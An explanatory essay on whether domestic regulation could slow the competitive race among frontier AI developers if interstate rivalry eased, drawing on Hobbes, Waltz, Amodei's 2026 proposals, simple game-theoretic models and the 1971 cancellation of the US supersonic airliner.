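# Could domestic regulation restrain the race between AI companies if rivalry between states subsided?

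## The argument that governments can tame companies but not each other

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" as a legal term for a model that can do many tasks, and sets extra duties for the most powerful ones.) Frontier developers compete for customers and investors, and many people fear that this leads to a company race, in which developers cut time or care from safety work because they worry that a rival will get ahead. Interstate rivalry is the contest between governments for military, economic or technological advantage. In AI, it is mainly between the United States and China.

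A government has several tools for restraining a race between companies. It can enforce a binding rule against a company's will, whereas a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it. Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until the government approves it. A pause is an order or law that stops an activity for a time. Under pre-release review, the government or a tester working for it examines a model before the developer releases it. The US Commerce Department has a unit for testing advanced models, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until 2026. American states can write their own rules, but federal law can override them, which is called preemption.

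Opponents of such rules often make the China argument, that binding rules on a country's own AI companies would let China or another rival overtake it. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on US technology policy, traces this argument through earlier fights over privacy rules and the breakup of Big Tech companies. It rests on a more general argument that governments can restrain companies but not each other.

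### The steps of the argument

1. Companies race because each fears losing to a rival. A developer that slows down alone bears the whole cost and hands its competitors the lead.
2. A government can bind every company on its territory at once, so no company loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying.
3. No authority can do the same to governments. A state that slows its own companies has no assurance that a rival state will slow its own.
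4. Fear of falling behind a rival state is therefore the main thing that keeps governments from binding frontier developers.
5. So if states stopped competing, domestic rules could end the company race.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that foreign rivalry is what keeps governments from regulating AI companies, and the earlier steps do not establish that claim. Even if companies do race, governments can bind them and nothing stands above governments, it follows only that foreign rivalry can deter a government from regulating. Rivalry may not be what deters governments now, and something else might deter them if it faded, such as lobbying, court rulings, party politics or a shortage of people able to test the models.

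Another limit is that a government binds only the companies on its own territory. Even if the United States and China settled their differences, a Chinese developer could still take customers from an American one that had paused for a safety review. Easing the rivalry between states would end the race between companies only if each government then regulated its own developers or kept unregulated foreign models out of its market.

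The evidence that racing is dangerous comes partly from expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists assessed 24 AI risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds in late 2025. They rated "competitive dynamics" 3.49 on a five-point scale of expected severity, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities. On average, they saw a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if governments and companies carried on as before.

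The panel also considered a future with pragmatic mitigations, in which only five risks stayed above 10%. Competition was not one of them, so the experts apparently thought feasible measures could reduce the danger from racing, though no risk on the list fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A bigger problem for the present question is that their definition covers racing by "AI developers or state-like actors" together, so we cannot tell from the figures which of the two races worried the experts more.

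A government could plausibly bind every company at once because there are so few of them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, count five to ten firms in the United States that produce frontier systems, each system costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Activity on that scale is hard to hide or move quickly.

Companies would have trouble slowing the race without the state, even if all of them wanted to. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pact among rivals to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. If a court found that the pact had no purpose except to restrict output, a safety motive would be unlikely to save it. A court would view a pact centered on joint safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable.

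### Hobbes and Waltz

The contrast between subjects who have a ruler and rulers who have none goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people living without a common power to keep them in check. They are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is safe. Hobbes names competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory as the three causes of quarrel. Distrust is closest to the company race. Someone who would happily live within modest bounds must still try to increase his power, Hobbes reasons, because others may attack and he cannot hold out for long by defence alone. A sovereign changes this by punishing whoever breaks the peace, so each person can keep it without fearing that others will attack.

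Hobbes expects the objection that people never lived in a state of war with no common ruler, and he answers partly by pointing to kings. They face one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' lands. He does not propose a sovereign over the kings. He thinks their condition is less miserable than that of individuals without a ruler, because kings who prepare for war also keep their subjects at work.

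Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, built a theory of international relations on the same contrast in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He describes domestic politics as hierarchic, since some are entitled to command and others must obey. He calls international politics anarchic, meaning that it has no ruler, not that it is chaotic. Each state therefore has to look after its own security. Even when two states would both gain by cooperating, each must ask which would gain more, since the other might use the difference against it. On this reasoning, a mutual slowdown in AI could fail even if both governments wanted it, because each suspected that the other would gain more.

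Neither Hobbes nor Waltz proves as much as the AI argument needs. A Hobbesian sovereign can restrain its subjects because it is stronger than any of them, but a government may not be stronger than a very rich company with allies in the legislature. Waltz describes a pressure on states, but states under that pressure can still sign and keep treaties.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this argument to AI in two essays in 2026. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners and called for a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that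 could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release.

He proposes different tools for countries than for companies. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share advanced chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules, with "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". Other governments would join for the benefits of membership. Nobody in this scheme could order a government to hold back a model, though Anthropic could receive such an order.

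In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, and proposed steps for individual companies, the industry and the world. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

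*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile column in The American Conservative, quotes the passage in which Amodei ranks his methods. He calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This is the second step of the argument. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he concedes that laws take time, so he says companies should set standards together in the meantime.

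Amodei likens the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This Hobbesian point seems right, because an evaluator with access but no power to punish can expose a company that cheats without being able to make it stop.

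Amodei accepts the contrast between companies and states, but he wants domestic rules now, without waiting for rivalry with China to ease. He also wants to protect the American lead with controls on chip exports and measures against the theft of models. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in AI development. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore holds that rivalry limits how strict a binding rule can be but does not rule one out.

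*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post from AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts, argues that it may be good to start with domestic rules. The post responds to a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had just asked Washington to support an international effort to pace AI development. It claims that domestic rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. If that is right, the China argument overstates the downside of regulating first.

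### What critics deny

Some critics argue that the state does not stand above the companies, because companies can capture it. Amodei acknowledges this danger, citing America's Gilded Age and the East India Company. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a column in Il Foglio, directs this criticism at Amodei, arguing that companies generally want rules as long as the rules suit them, and that a duty Anthropic has already accepted would raise its rivals' costs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but does not trust the industry to restrain itself.

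Another group calls the China argument a pretext, useful to companies that would rather stay unregulated.

Finally, some argue that states can bind one another. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development. They also compare futures without a halt in a table, which lists "corporate racing" as a drawback of light regulation and "arms race" as a drawback of a US national project to build advanced AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. On their account, a state that takes charge of its companies in order to win replaces a race between companies with a race between states. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a limited precedent for states binding one another. The New Indian Express columnist points out that it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere,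 in space and under water, which other states could detect from afar, but left out underground tests, which they could not.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that the government could rein in AI companies may mean that it has the power to do so, that it would use that power, or that its rules would slow the companies down, and one of these may be true when another is not.

The AI Futures Project researchers think the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. In their simplest option, it would order companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training new models. This does not settle whether American courts would uphold such an order.

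Willingness is harder to judge, since a government may hold back for several reasons at once. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. A government may also be willing to regulate, but on the companies' terms. Reported spending on federal lobbying reached $5.3 billion in 2025, about one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main federal market regulators, and the Il Foglio columnist argues that companies spend such sums to get rules that suit them, not to get fewer rules. According to a column in The New Indian Express, President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", which is the China argument in brief, but has also called fear of AI a "hoax". Someone who believes the fear is a hoax would have little reason to regulate AI even if the rivalry with China ended.

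Regulations differ in how much they would slow a developer. A law that makes a developer publish its safety procedures is binding but takes little of its time. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one to two years, and judges the burden of safety rules too small to matter by comparison. A stricter proposal, one of the AI Futures Project's options, would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The argument that regulation would help China catch up has some force against a rule like that and very little against a duty to publish. How much force depends on questions that *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists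 as open, including how far behind China is and how much American progress contributes to Chinese progress.

### Four questions for every case

Governments have tried to restrain companies many times, in AI and in other hazardous technologies, sometimes with a foreign competitor close behind. Four questions bring out what each attempt can show:

1. Was foreign rivalry present, and did the people deciding cite it?
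2. Did the state bind the companies?
3. What blocked or weakened the rule?
4. Did the companies' conduct change?

If a government imposed a binding rule on its companies while a foreign rival was close and officials said so, rivalry did not prevent regulation in that case. If a rule failed and nobody had mentioned a rival, something else stopped it. Many cases will be less clear, because a politician who cites China may have other reasons to oppose a bill, and a speech rarely shows which reason decided the vote. It also matters whether companies changed their conduct, because a law can pass and have no effect, for instance when it requires only what they already do.

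## What a regulator changes in a race, with a worked example

A regulator can stop a race by changing what each company gains from going fast. Two small games show how large that change has to be and why it is harder to make between states. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for the player.

### Two companies

In this example, two AI developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Being careful means finishing safety work before a release. If both are careful, each scores 3. If only one is fast, it wins most of the customers and scores 5, while the careful one scores 1. If both are fast, neither gains customers from the other and both run more risk, so each scores 2. The table lists A's score first.

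| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Going fast gives A 5 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. A therefore goes fast whatever it expects B to do, and so does B. Each ends up with 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful does not solve it, because each company still gains 2 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

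Now suppose a regulator penalizes any company that goes fast. Going fast is worth an extra 2 against a careful rival and an extra 1 against a fast one, so a penalty above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies are then careful, neither is penalized, and each gets 3. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each company would be careful if its rival were fast but fast if its rival were careful, so one of them would probably still race.

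Gan (2026) built a more detailed model with three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each divides its computing power among customers, safety work and research that makes its models more capable. Speeding up improves a company's chance of leading the market and raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but the company takes into account only a third of the risk it adds. In the main scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research, set to maximize their joint profits, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down somewhat and the probability would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common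 limit. The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the gap between one company's restraint and a common rule is more informative than the percentages.

Companies might also slow down without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research. In the model, the firms race when the danger is low, restraint is the stable outcome when it is high, and either can happen in between.

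The small game can reproduce the middle case. Suppose that whenever anyone goes fast, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that reduces both scores to zero. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 2.5 on average, which is less than 3, so two careful companies have no reason to speed up. But two fast companies have no reason to slow down either, since each gets 1 and would get only 0.5 by being careful alone. In this case a regulator mainly has to assure each company that the other will be careful, and it can do that with a smaller penalty. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Disclosure rules could therefore help even if they did not limit speed.

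### Fines and detection

A company that might escape detection will compare its gain with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *Law, Public Enforcement of*, treat the probability and the size of a sanction as basic elements of the economics of enforcement. In the company game, the product has to exceed 2:

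- With a 50% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 4.
- With a 10% chance, it must exceed 20, which is four times the prize of 5 for winning the race.

A government could in theory make up for poor detection with enormous fines, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Courts or legislators may also balk at a fine several times what the company stood to gain. Fines therefore deter little unless the government can detect violations. Blocking a release also depends on detection, since officials must first know that the model is dangerous. Whether governments have the staff to find out is a separate question.

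*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that sell access to AI models and the firms that build products on them. Those firms bear some of the cost of unsafe models, so they will pay more for safer ones, and competition among them generally raises spending on safety. Audits and fines raise it further without using public money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and might slow adoption. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

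What the regulator penalizes also matters. In Gan's model, raising safety work from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to only 54%, because the companies respond by putting more of the rest into capability research. Adding a common limit on research lowers the probability to 4%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

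### Two states

In the second game, two governments each decide whether to regulate their own companies. If both regulate, each gets 4, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one regulates, it gets 3 and the other gets 3.5. The government that doesn't regulate benefits from its faster companies but also bears part of the added risk, so it does slightly worse than if both had regulated.

Rivalry is a weight, *w*, on a state's lead over the other, which is the difference between their two scores. A state with *w* = 0 cares only about its own score. If only one state regulates, the other leads by 0.5, so the non-regulator's score becomes 3.5 + 0.5*w* and the regulator's becomes 3 − 0.5*w*. If both make the same choice, neither leads. The table gives one state's score.

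| | The other regulates | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulate** | 4 | 3 − 0.5*w* |
| **Do not regulate** | 3.5 + 0.5*w* | 2 |

Regulating is the better answer to a state that regulates if 4 is more than 3.5 + 0.5*w*, which means *w* below 1. It is the better answer to a state that does not regulate if 3 − 0.5*w* is more than 2, which means *w* below 2. This gives different results depending on the strength of the rivalry:

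- **Below 1**, each state regulates whatever the other does.
- **Between 1 and 2**, each does the opposite of the other. At *w* = 1.5, for instance, staying unregulated beats regulating by 4.25 to 4 if the other regulates, but loses by 2 to 2.25 if it does not.
- **Above 2**, neither regulates, although both would be better off if both did.

The China argument describes the last case, which is the prisoner's dilemma again, with no authority to fine the players. But when rivalry is weaker, a state may regulate even if its rival refuses, because two unregulated races are worse for it than falling somewhat behind.

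*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar weight, the size of the winner's advantage, to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins faces no such risk. If the winner's advantage were zero, racing would add that risk without any benefit.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes stronger rivalry. Each of two countries scores 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances in secret without being stopped, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that catches its rival cheating can restart its own program. This takes the place of a fine by cutting the cheater's score from 3.2 to 1.0, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than pausing. However, the time available to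 catch a cheater shrinks because chips accumulate during a pause. A secret program would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start but only about 6 months after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold only until about month 19 unless monitoring becomes cheaper or the two sides do more safety research. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the date is an illustration.

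The same paper looks at a leader that slows down alone. If the follower is six months behind and mostly learns from the leader, it needs 12 months to catch up after the leader halts, since there is less and less to copy. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that American rules would slow China too, but only weakly, because Gan took both figures from that group. Gan also finds that some domestic rules raise the global risk when the follower keeps racing, because they slow the leader late, when both countries have very capable models.

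### Why low rivalry may not be enough

Suppose rivalry disappears, so that *w* = 0, but one government counts its companies' profits and not the risk. Its payoff from being the only one not to regulate might then rise from 3.5 to 4.5. That is more than the 4 it gets if both regulate, so it prefers to leave its companies alone. The other government still gets 3 by regulating and 2 by stopping, so it may well continue, and the first can profit from the other's restraint.

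The example changes only one number. A government that ignored the risk completely would also give a higher score to the outcome in which neither state regulates, and if that score rose above 3, the government would not regulate in any case. Rivalry makes the problem worse. Changing 3.5 to 4.5 gives the lone non-regulator a lead of 1.5, and the value of *w* above which neither state regulates falls from 2 to two-thirds.

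A government might undercount the risk because companies lobby it, or because the profits come before an election and the harm comes after. Even a government that counts its own losses in full can still undercount the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that two players who each count only their own loss from global ruin will deploy advanced AI too early, since their combined loss is twice what either one counts.

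### Companies that can move

In the company game, one regulator governed both companies. If B is in another country and stays fast, a rule that makes A careful lowers A's score from 2 to 1, so A will lobby against it. A would welcome a rule that bound both companies, which would raise its score to 3, and would most like a rule that bound only B, which would raise it to 5.

A could also move abroad. Going fast there while B stays careful at home would give A a payoff of 5 instead of 3, so A would leave if the move itself reduced that payoff by less than 2.

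Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a sequence of such decisions. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies can withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China over its censorship laws. Governments also compete for AI investment, which lets companies play them off against each other. Exploiting the differences between countries' rules is called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that a January 2025 executive order, which cancelled several Biden-era safety measures, may have invited companies to move to the United States.

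Governments could prevent arbitrage by agreeing on common rules, but their interests differ. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure for harmonization among "clubs of countries that share similar interests", but also pressure towards isolation because so much is at stake. If each country wrote its own rules, companies would have to build separate products for different markets and would lose economies of scale.

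Moving abroad is harder for a frontier developer than for most software companies. Its main input is computing power, which requires chips, data centers and a lot of electricity. It can change its registered address in weeks, but it cannot move its data centers. Export controls may keep it from shipping advanced chips, and many of its researchers may not want to emigrate. Moving is hardest for a company that owns its data centers and needs them all for its next model, and easier for one that rents or has not yet chosen where to build. Strict rules may therefore affect where companies build new data centers before they drive out existing ones.

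Whether moving helps also depends on what the rule covers. A rule on training applies where the computers are, so a developer can escape it by training elsewhere and serving customers from abroad. A rule on sales applies to foreign companies too, so a developer can escape it only by giving up the market. That loss is serious in the United States and smaller in a small country. To enforce a rule on sales, the government must still be willing to block foreign services, and blocking is difficult if users can download the model and run it themselves.

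### Domestic politics and foreign bargaining

The state game treats each government as one player with one set of preferences. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, objects that the officials who run a state usually disagree about what the national interest requires. He pictures a leader playing at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, agencies and interest groups. A move that makes sense at one table can be unwise at the other.

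An international deal needs approval at home, either by a formal vote or through the cooperation of the groups that must carry it out. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval the "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that a concession would never pass at home, but it also makes failure more likely. Win-sets shrink when people at home would lose little if talks failed, or when the approval rules are strict, as in the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty.

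Putnam distinguishes cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A president who promised China a pause in AI development could face the same problem if the pause needed a new law. Chinese negotiators would have to judge his influence over Congress as well as his sincerity.

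Bargaining with other governments can also make domestic rules easier to pass. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to end price controls on domestic oil. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted on its own. Some American officials invited foreign governments to press the United States harder to cut its oil imports. The governments kept nearly all their promises. Putnam concludes that they would very probably not have adopted the policies on the same scale or schedule without the summit, and that foreign pressure would not have been enough without supporters at home.

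An AI agreement could work the same way if it offered something no domestic law can, such as a rival's restraint. A legislator who opposed limits on American companies alone might vote for limits that also bound Chinese ones. But on Putnam's account, somebody in each government would already have to want the limits for their own reasons.

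## The American supersonic airliner, cancelled in 1971 despite foreign rivals

In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, although the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership were already flying theirs. Supporters of the American plane warned about these rivals and lost anyway. The case is therefore a harder test of the claim that foreign rivalry prevents restraint than the halts to gene splicing, nuclear plants and deep-water drilling, which involved no foreign race. In a separate decision two years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, restraining companies by regulation rather than by withdrawing funding.

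### A government program to answer Concorde

President Kennedy launched the program in 1963, when Britain and France were developing Concorde and the Soviet Union was planning its own supersonic airliner. Boeing won the government's design competition for the aircraft, and General Electric won for the engines. The plane was meant to be larger and faster than Concorde. NZPA-Reuter's March 1971 news report *U.S. supersonic project set-back* called it a 300-seat rival to Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144.

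The public paid most of the cost. John Moss, a California congressman who attended a White House briefing on the plan in 1963, remembered a ceiling of $750 million on federal spending. By the end of March 1971 the government would have spent $864 million, according to figures that Thomas Pelly of Washington, Boeing's home state, put in the Congressional Record (1971). Pelly said that finishing two prototypes would cost another $478 million and that cancelling would cost $178 million. The cancellation figure included $59 million that some people thought the government morally owed to airlines that had put money into the project.

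The prototypes would not have been ready for sale. Sidney Yates of Illinois, who led the opposition in the House, expected Boeing to need another $3 billion to $4 billion to deliver a commercial plane, and to ask the government for it. The government was to recover its investment through a payment on each plane, which would take 300 sales. By comparison, airlines around the world had bought or ordered 673 of Boeing's successful 707 since 1958.

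Jack Brooks of Texas had supported the program from the start, partly to keep American companies dominant in aviation. He turned against it because Boeing would owe the government its normal royalties only if the production plane was designed to fly at least 2.2 times the speed of sound. If airlines preferred a slower plane, taxpayers could lose most of their investment.

### What the two sides said about the rivals

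In the first part of the House debate on March 18, 1971, also printed in the Congressional Record, ten members argued for the plane at some length. Three of them pointed to the foreign aircraft:

- John McFall of California, who managed the bill, said that American airlines would have to buy other countries' subsidized planes if there was no American one.
- Lawrence Williams of Pennsylvania said that supersonic airliners already existed, so Congress was only deciding whether the United States would build one.
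- Tom Steed of Oklahoma compared the program to a poker game against Russia, England and France, with $1.1 billion of American money in the pot. If the United States folded, he said, only the other players could gain.

Three more spoke generally about keeping the American lead. Robert Giaimo of Connecticut, for instance, said that 80% of the world's civil aircraft were American-made and that the country could compete with Japan only in advanced technology. The other four relied mainly on the money already spent, the jobs at stake, doubts about the environmental evidence, or a promise to review the plane's effects later. McFall counted 13,000 existing jobs and 50,000 future ones.

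The executive branch used the rivalry argument too. A U.S. Department of Transportation official said in a speech that the environment and economic competition had overshadowed all other subjects in the previous year or so, with the competition coming from Concorde and, to a lesser degree, the Tu-144. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, President Nixon praised the country's willingness "to maintain technological leadership". He also promised that production would not begin until all environmental concerns had been satisfied.

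Opponents replied that the rivals were wasting their money. Yates said Concorde was no threat because an official of the British airline BOAC had put its operating costs at twice those of the Boeing 747. He added that no country had bought a Soviet plane. Edward Roybal of California noted that Concorde had yet to find a buyer. Jerome Waldie, also of California, asked why private investors would not finance the American plane if it was such a good prospect. He was unmoved by the Soviet subsidy because he expected a Communist government to pay for its airliners.

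The environmental dispute was about noise and the upper atmosphere. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud crack, the sonic boom. Brooks said engineers had not mastered it. James McDonald, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Arizona, testified that the planes would probably cause more skin cancer. He feared that water vapor from their engines would thin the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research answered that the effect would be almost imperceptible. One supporter of the plane attacked McDonald for telling an earlier committee that some UFOs seemed to have occupants.

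Supporters argued that Congress should finish the prototypes and use them to settle the environmental questions. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the president, said that test flights by one or two aircraft could never show what a whole fleet would do to the stratosphere. Fear of environmental damage probably did not decide the House vote. McFall said the debate had been mostly about economics, and Waldie opposed the plane even though he thought the environmental case was not specific enough on its own.

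### The votes

The Senate changed its mind in about a year, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. In December 1969 senators rejected an attempt to remove the plane's funding by 58 votes to 22, and in December 1970 they approved one by 52 to 41.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 17, 1969 | Senate | Remove the funds | Rejected, 22–58 | Voteview |
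| Dec. 3, 1970 | Senate | Remove $289.9 million | Passed, 52–41 | Voteview |
| Mar. 18, 1971 | House | Remove the funds | Passed, 215–204 | NZPA-Reuter |
| Mar. 24, 1971 | Senate | Restore the funds | Rejected, 46–51 | Voteview |
| May 12, 1971 | House | Continue the funding | Passed, 201–195 | Voteview |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | Remove $85.3 million | Passed, 58–37 | Voteview |
| July 29, 1971 | House | Accept the Senate's amendment on closing the program | Passed, 307–99 | Voteview |

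House and Senate negotiators restored the program's funding in December 1970, but the Senate killed their compromise on December 29, as Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) recounts. Congress then funded the program only through March 1971, which forced that month's votes. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported that senators had voted no despite pressure from the administration, labor and industry.

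Private investors did not step in. The day after the Senate vote, NZPA-Reuter reported that the program had little chance of finding enough money elsewhere. Aviation Week (1971) reported that by early April, people at Boeing and General Electric thought the program could not be revived.

The program ended even though it had foreign rivals and officials and legislators cited them. But the March votes were close. Six House members or three senators could have reversed their chamber's result by switching sides, and the House did reverse itself in May. The argument about foreign planes may have persuaded many members, though not enough to save the program.

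### The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land

Congress refused to fund the supersonic airliner but did not forbid anyone to build or fly one, so Boeing could have continued with money from other sources. In 1973, the FAA restricted how companies could use the technology by barring civil aircraft, American or foreign, from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special authorization.

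In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms by producing 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months, and it ended the tests early after residents complained of damage. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to lift its 1973 ban on overland supersonic flight, attributes the ban to public anger at tests like these. Researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, so the FAA prohibited the speeds that caused booms. In 1978 it also prohibited planes flying to or from American airports from causing booms offshore that reach the country.

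Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, but no airline could fly it supersonically between New York and Los Angeles. A 1975 House amendment sought to keep foreign supersonic airliners out of federally funded airports, and the League of Conservation Voters (1975) noted that the Environmental Protection Agency opposed letting them land. British Airways and Air France nevertheless flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, and the FAA exempted the early aircraft from its 1978 limits on takeoff and landing noise.

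It is hard to tell how many sales Concorde lost because of the ban. Airlines already doubted its economics in 1971, two years before the FAA acted, and losing the American overland market made the aircraft even harder to sell.

The ban is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because by 1973 no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell, and the makers that lost most were foreign. Politicians worried about American leadership in aviation had little reason to object. The case shows that a government can enforce a lasting rule on a technology in which other countries lead, but not that the government would have done so if Boeing had been about to deliver its first planes.

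### The order to lift it

The US ban on overland supersonic flight outlasted Concorde. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", directing the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. FLYING's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* reports that the order was meant to restore American leadership and to take advantage of advances in noise reduction that make such flights safe and commercially viable.

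The technical reason was real. In February 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a test plane faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. It used Mach cutoff, a technique in which the pilot flies at a height and speed where the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upward.

The FAA's proposal, published in the summer of 2026, would let airlines fly at supersonic speed over land if the pressure change on the ground stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot and they convinced the agency they could stay within that limit. The FAA says its concerns about sonic booms "remain true today". The proposal would not yet allow aircraft designed to make a softer boom, such as the one NASA is testing, if they exceeded the limit. The FAA also decided not to wait for the UN's aviation agency, which does not expect to finish a standard for such aircraft until 2031. The FAA lists a leading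 role for the United States in setting global standards as one of the rule's benefits.

The ban is still law. Comments on the proposal closed on August 17, 2026, and later that month the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the rulemaking as pending. The FAA still has to propose noise limits for takeoff and landing, and Trump's order sets a June 2027 deadline for final standards. The House passed a bill with the same aim in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

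Foreign competition probably helped bring about the repeal, but it had not been enough to end the ban during the 27 years that Concorde flew. The change came when an American company had a plane to test and a way to avoid the noise. The government is replacing the ban with a noise limit, so people on the ground keep much of their protection.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Congress could end the airliner by declining to fund it, and either chamber could do that alone. In May 1971 the Senate stopped the program even though a House majority wanted to continue. Nixon also wanted the plane but could not make Congress fund it. Frontier AI developers rely on private investment and sales, so they can continue if Congress does nothing. A law to slow them would need both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If Boeing's plane had been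 privately funded, the same members with the same opinions would probably have failed to stop it, since neither chamber came near two-thirds against it in March. The FAA's ban is closer to what AI regulation would require. The agency could impose it without a new vote because it already had legal power over aircraft noise.

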